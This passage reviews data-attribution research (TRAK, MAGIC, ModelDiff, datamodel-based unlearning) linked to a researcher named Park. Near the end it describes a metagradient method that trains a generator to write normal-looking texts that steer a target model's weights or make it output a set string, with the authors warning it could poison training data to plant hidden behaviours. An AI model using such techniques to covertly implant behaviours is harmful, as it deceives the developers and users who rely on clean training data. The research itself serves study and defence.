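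Because the facts were invented, the model could not have known or inferred the answer from somewhere else, which rules out one of the 2023 explanations. Repetition is harder to judge. If 50 texts state the same fact, removing any one of them may change very little, so a low score for each is not necessarily wrong, but that doesn't explain why irrelevant texts should rank higher.

Yu and colleagues put much of the blame on the factor (1 − pᵢ), which is close to zero when a model is confident about a word, even if that word states the fact in question. They repeated the 2023 removal test on FTRACE-TREX with and without the factor. At the largest number of removals, removing the examples TRAK selected cut accuracy by 8% with the factor and 40% without it. The 8% drop is far below the 34% from 2023, so the original result evidently depends on details of the setup. The 40% drop suggests that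 TRAK's gradients contained useful information that the factor was suppressing.

A related problem may affect the gradients themselves. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false or multiple choice. Questions from different benchmarks had similar gradients if they shared a format, with an adjusted similarity of about 0.4. Questions from the same benchmark in different kinds of format had a similarity near zero. They did not test TRAK, which discounts common directions in the gradients and might be less affected. Still, the results would fit TRAK's trouble with irrelevant texts that look like the question.

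### MAGIC

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculated exactly how a tiny change in each training example's weight would affect the trained model's output, rather than approximating the network. This effect is a metagradient, the derivative of the output with respect to a choice made before training. Park was not an author, but Ilyas and Engstrom thanked him, among others, for discussions and feedback.

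For the flats it was easy: the price rose by 20 for each unit of weight on flat C. For a network, MAGIC works backwards through the whole training run. At each step, it calculates how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the final output, and then adds up the contributions. Storing every intermediate state would take too much space, so the algorithm keeps a few and recomputes the others when it needs them. The prediction for a changed training set is then the same kind of straight-line estimate as before:

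predicted output = original output + Σᵢ (metagradient for example i) × (change in its weight)

Datamodels and TRAK predict the average result of training again from scratch, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC predicts what one particular model would have done with different data, keeping its random starting point and the order of its examples fixed. This removes chance variation and makes near-perfect prediction possible.

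They removed a random 1% of the training data and compared each method's predictions with the results of retraining. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, while the existing methods reached about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model from Google, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, and the existing methods did no better than guessing. TRAK's scores here are not comparable with its scores from 2023. The 2023 test removed half of the data and averaged over several models, whereas this one required predicting a single run, which puts a method for predicting averages at a disadvantage.

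MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data are removed, because its straight-line approximation is accurate only close to the original training set. It also requires small changes in the data to have smooth effects on training, which sometimes means changing the training procedure. Each output needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, TRAK was 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC. But TRAK's running time hardly grows with the number of photographs, so it becomes faster than MAGIC somewhere between 20 and 100 photographs.

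Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, including Ilyas, reduced this computation in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026). One backward pass can measure a weighted mixture of many outputs, so they chose a few informative mixtures and estimated the individual effects from those. Their methods outperformed alternatives that used the same amount of computation on CIFAR-10 and on a small language model. Others have begun to use MAGIC. *GUILD* (2026) applies it to imitation learning to estimate how each recorded demonstration affects the performance of a system trained to copy them.

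### The colleagues

Ilyas was an equal first author of *Datamodels*, *TRAK* and *MAGIC*. He is now at Carnegie Mellon University, where Chen and colleagues list him under both Software and Societal Systems and Electrical and Computer Engineering. Engstrom was also an equal first author of *Datamodels* and *MAGIC*, and was in MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department when *MAGIC* appeared in April 2025. Georgiev, then also at MIT, was an equal first author of *TRAK* and later worked with Park on machine unlearning. Leclerc co-wrote *Datamodels* and *TRAK* with Park and led the work on FFCV. Mądry, Park's doctoral adviser, was the last author of both papers, the customary place for the head of a research group.

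## What did he do with these methods, at MIT and afterwards?

Datamodels are formulas that predict how a model would behave if it were trained on different data. At MIT, Park and his colleagues used them to compare ways of training a network and to make a network forget part of its training data. At Stanford, he worked on the reverse problem of writing training data that will have a chosen effect.

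### Comparing two ways of training

Two networks can be about equally accurate and still rely on different things in a photograph. One may recognise a cat by its fur and another by its outline. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, proposed a way to find such differences without having to guess them in advance. Harshay Shah, Park and Ilyas were equal first authors and Mądry was the last author, all of them at MIT. (According to dblp's *Harshay Shah*, Shah wrote another paper with Ilyas and Mądry in 2024, on breaking a model's predictions down into the computations behind them.)

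A network that relies on fur should depend on training photographs with similar fur, and one that relies on outlines should depend on animals in similar poses. Datamodels can reveal this, because their weights refer to the same training photographs whichever network they describe. To compare procedure A with procedure B, the method goes as follows:

1. Compute a datamodel for every test photograph under each procedure, and scale each one to length 1.
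2. For each photograph, take A's datamodel and subtract the part that points in the same direction as B's.
3. Run PCA on what is left, to find the weighted combinations of training photographs that account for most of the variation.
4. For each combination, pick out the test photographs that match it best and look for something they have in common.
5. Add that feature to other photographs and measure how much the predictions change under each procedure.

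Suppose there are only two training photographs, and a test photograph has the datamodel (0.6, 0.8) under A and (1, 0) under B. Removing the part that A shares with B, (0.6, 0), leaves (0, 0.8), so only the second training photograph distinguishes A from B. Subtracting B's whole datamodel would give (−0.4, 0.8), which would also flag the first photograph, although both procedures use it.

In their best-known example, A used data augmentation, meaning random flips and crops of the photographs during training, and B did not. One of the groups that ModelDiff picked out consisted of spiders on webs. Shah and colleagues therefore laid a web pattern over random photographs. This raised the average confidence in "spider" by 15% in networks trained with augmentation and by 1% in those trained without it. (These figures are from the introduction. The detailed results have 11% and 1% for a web at 30%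 opacity.) They tested other features and procedures in the same way:

| Feature added | Label | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spider web | Spider | +15% with augmentation, +1% without |
| Yellow polka dots | Salamander | +14% with augmentation, +2% without |
| Yellow patch | Landbird | −4% with pre-training on ImageNet, +12% without |
| Human face | Landbird | +4% with pre-training on ImageNet, −1% without |
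| High-contrast rectangles | Truck | +7% with a low learning rate and large batches, +2% with the opposite |

Despite the web result, the networks were more accurate with augmentation (89%) than without it (81%), and a web is a reasonable clue that a photograph contains a spider. Pre-training stopped networks from relying on one misleading cue but led them to rely on another.

 

The tests confirm that these differences exist, but not that they are the most important ones, since a person still has to look at each group and guess what its members share. Comparing datamodels does reveal more than comparing predictions. When Shah and colleagues kept only the photographs on which both kinds of network gave the same answer, they found similar differences. They also got similar results with a tenth as many trained networks.

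Park contributed to two other applications in these years. *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) studied how a network trained on one collection of images is adapted to another task. Removing the most harmful ImageNet classes raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.2% to 83.6%. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) adapted TRAK to diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. It traced each step back to training images, rather than only the finished picture.

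### Making a model forget

Suppose somebody asks a company to delete their photographs after it has trained a network on them. Retraining without the photographs (the *forget set*) would solve the problem, but it takes a lot of computation. A common shortcut is to train the existing network a little further, raising its error on the forget set while keeping it low on everything else.

It is hard to know how much the error on the forget set should rise. If the set contains an ordinary picture of a dog, a retrained network would probably still recognise it from all the other dogs, so the error should hardly rise. For a very unusual picture, it should rise a lot. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) calls this the problem of missing targets and uses datamodels to supply them. Kristian Georgiev, Roy Rinberg, Park and Shivam Garg were equal first authors, and Park did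 most of his share of the work at MIT.

Their method, datamodel matching, first predicts what a retrained network would output on a photograph x:

target(x) = f(x) − Σᵢ wᵢ(x)

Here f(x) is the existing network's output, wᵢ(x) is the datamodel weight of training photograph i, and the sum covers the forget set. The method then fine-tunes the network to bring its outputs close to these targets on the forget set and on a sample of the other training photographs. In the example of the flats, forgetting flat C would give a target of 240 − 45 = 195. Retraining without flat C gives 210, so the target is off by 15, and a model fine-tuned to match it would be too.

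To test the method, Georgiev and colleagues compared 100 networks that had "forgotten" the photographs with 100 that had never trained on them. For each photograph, they measured how much the distribution of margins differed between the two groups, with 0 meaning no difference. An older test measures only whether an adversary can tell forgotten photographs from ones the network never saw. A network reduced to random guessing would pass that test but do badly on the new one.

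They first tried fine-tuning towards the true outputs of a retrained network. This tested whether the fine-tuning works, but it has no practical use, since anyone who has the retrained network can simply use it. It took less than 5% of the computation of full retraining, whereas training from scratch needed more than 60% to do equally well on the forget set. Fine-tuning towards datamodel predictions instead worked nearly as well, and better than all the earlier fine-tuning methods tested. Several of those methods did worse overall than leaving the network unchanged.

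The comparison leaves out the large amount of computation needed to estimate the datamodels. In one experiment, Georgiev and colleagues varied the number of networks used for this from 1,000 to 40,000. For a single deletion request, retraining one network would take far less computation. They treat estimating the datamodels as a one-time step whose computation can be spread over many requests, but they tested only single requests and acknowledge that the datamodels may need recalibrating after many updates.

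Using TRAK cut the computation needed for the predictions by a factor of 1,000. This reduced the quality of forgetting, but the method still beat the earlier ones. The quality of forgetting levelled off as the number of networks grew, even while the datamodels' LDS kept rising, so very accurate datamodels may be unnecessary.

Georgiev and colleagues tried a simplification that kept only the weight of each forgotten photograph on itself and ignored its effects on others. This worked when the forgotten photographs were chosen at random, but failed when they were related, because similar photographs reinforce one another.

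Missing targets only partly explain the method's success. Georgiev and colleagues also studied ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squares of the weights. In ridge regression, further training on the remaining data always reaches the right answer eventually, so no targets are needed. They removed five of 100 examples, each with 400 variables, and found that fine-tuning towards the correct outputs still reached the right answer faster, unless the penalty was very strong.

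This is because almost all of the necessary change was in directions that the remaining examples do not affect, and training on the forgotten examples moves the model in those directions. The advantage is larger when each step uses only a random part of the data. Georgiev and colleagues proved that the expected squared distance from the right answer then shrinks exponentially with matching, but no faster than about 1/t² after t steps with ordinary training. Ordinary training is slower because individual examples keep pulling the model away from the overall solution, whereas in matching that solution is also the best one for each example.

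The method has worked less well on the photographs it is supposed to leave alone. On some of them, the fine-tuned networks still differed from retrained ones, perhaps because the fine-tuning undid some of the original overfitting. The method also needs a prediction for every class, so the computation required grows quickly with the number of classes and would be especially large for language models.

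### Writing training data for a chosen effect

In the Stanford paper on synthetic data, Thrush and colleagues trained one language model, the generator, to write texts that would change a second model, the target, in a chosen way. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and the rewarded ones become more likely. The most direct way to reward the generator is to have it write a dataset, train the target on that dataset, and score the target. But this gives only one reward per training run, and they estimate that it could take thousands of times as much computation as ordinary reinforcement learning.

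Their alternative, the *dataset policy gradient*, rewards each generated text separately. The target trains on a set of these texts, and each text's reward is its metagradient, which is how much the target's final score would change if that text had slightly more weight in training. This is calculated much as in MAGIC. Suppose three paraphrases of the same article get rewards of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. The average is 0.1, so the generator becomes more likely to write texts like the first and less likely to write texts like the third.

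Adding up small individual effects is not the same as measuring the effect of a whole dataset, as the flats showed. Thrush and colleagues proved a limit on how far the resulting update can be from the ideal one. The error is at most of the order of

η^(1/4) / √B + √(ηT)

where η is the target's learning rate, B is the number of texts in each batch and T is the number of training steps. The approximation is therefore good when batches are large and the learning rate is small enough for ηT to be small too. The proof assumes certain smoothness conditions, a simpler update for the generator than the one in the experiments, and a target that trains with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method of adjusting a network's weights. The successful experiments used a different optimiser, Adam. Thrush and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for Adam, but they have not proved it.

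In one experiment, they chose a square of 21 by 21 weights in the last layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and tried to make training raise some of them and lower others in the pattern of a QR code. In each of 200 rounds, the generator wrote 98,304 paraphrases of Wikipedia articles, and a fresh copy of GPT-2 trained on them for 96 steps. At the end, colouring the weights by whether they had gone up or down produced a QR code that scans.

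They had the resources to run this only once. It is very unlikely that 441 weights formed the right pattern by chance, so one run is enough to show that the method can work, but not how reliably. A smaller version, with the number 67 drawn in 42 weights, gives some idea of its reliability. Only the setup with Adam and 96 training steps per reward got every weight right, and it needed a second attempt with different articles. The generated texts still looked like normal paraphrases.

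In other experiments, when the score measured how well the target predicted German, Spanish, French or Italian text, the generator learned to write its paraphrases in that language, although its instructions did not mention translation. It also learned to produce a particular string of 32 characters.

All of this depended on using Adam to calculate the rewards. SGD changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam also divides the change by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients tend to be. After a single step of SGD, a text's metagradient reduces to the inner product of two gradients, one for the text and one for the score. This inner product is a standard approximation in data attribution. With Adam, the metagradient has extra terms, and they turned out to be essential.

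Thrush and colleagues tried up to 14 learning rates for SGD but kept their initial choice for Adam, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain why SGD failed. They also used Adam to train a target on texts from a generator that had learned from SGD-based rewards. This failed too, so the problem was in the rewards and not just in how the target trained. They suggest revisiting older results on data attribution, which usually ignore the optimiser.

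They also warn that an attacker could use the technique to plant biases or behaviours by subtly poisoning training data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI research organisation Transluce, later used the technique as one of several ways to look for ordinary-seeming training data with unexpected effects on a model's behaviour.

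### Positions on the field

In the 2024 ICML tutorial, Park, Ilyas, Georgiev and Engstrom argued that data attribution is useful for building models as well as for studying them. The last chapter of their notes, *Data attribution in the wild*, gives a general recipe in which one writes a problem in terms of model outputs, then replaces those outputs with an attribution method's predictions. Datamodel matching starts this way. To choose training data, one would look for the subset with the lowest predicted error on the tasks of interest. An attacker could instead look for the examples that would do the most damage. The four argue that understanding such attacks also helps defend against them.

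They are more cautious about using attribution to explain a model's mistakes. In their example, a classifier mislabels a photograph of a plane at sunset, and the most important training examples suggest that it associates sunsets with boats. They treat this as a hypothesis to test, for instance by removing the sunset from the photograph.

They also acknowledged that companies had hardly adopted these methods in their products. They thought this was partly because practitioners didn't know about the methods and academics saw them as merely descriptive, but also because the methods weren't accurate enough to be reliable at large scale. TRAK's later difficulties with language models support that last point. Even so, they expected data attribution to become a standard part of machine learning within five to ten years, between 2029 and 2034.

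The NeurIPS workshops that Park helped to organise in 2023 and 2024 had a wider scope. In their description of the 2024 workshop, Elisa Nguyen, Park and their four co-organisers asked how a model's behaviour depends on its training data, its internal parts and the choice of algorithm. For example, they asked how training on computer code affects reasoning in other areas. They gave concerns about harmful model behaviour as a reason for the research, and cited work suggesting that such behaviour can be traced to training data or to a model's architecture and size.

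These are all joint positions. On his homepage, Park describes his own interest as the science of machine learning and does not discuss AI risk or governance. The April 2026 copy of the page lists no papers from Google DeepMind, but it also lacks the synthetic data paper, so the list may be out of date.
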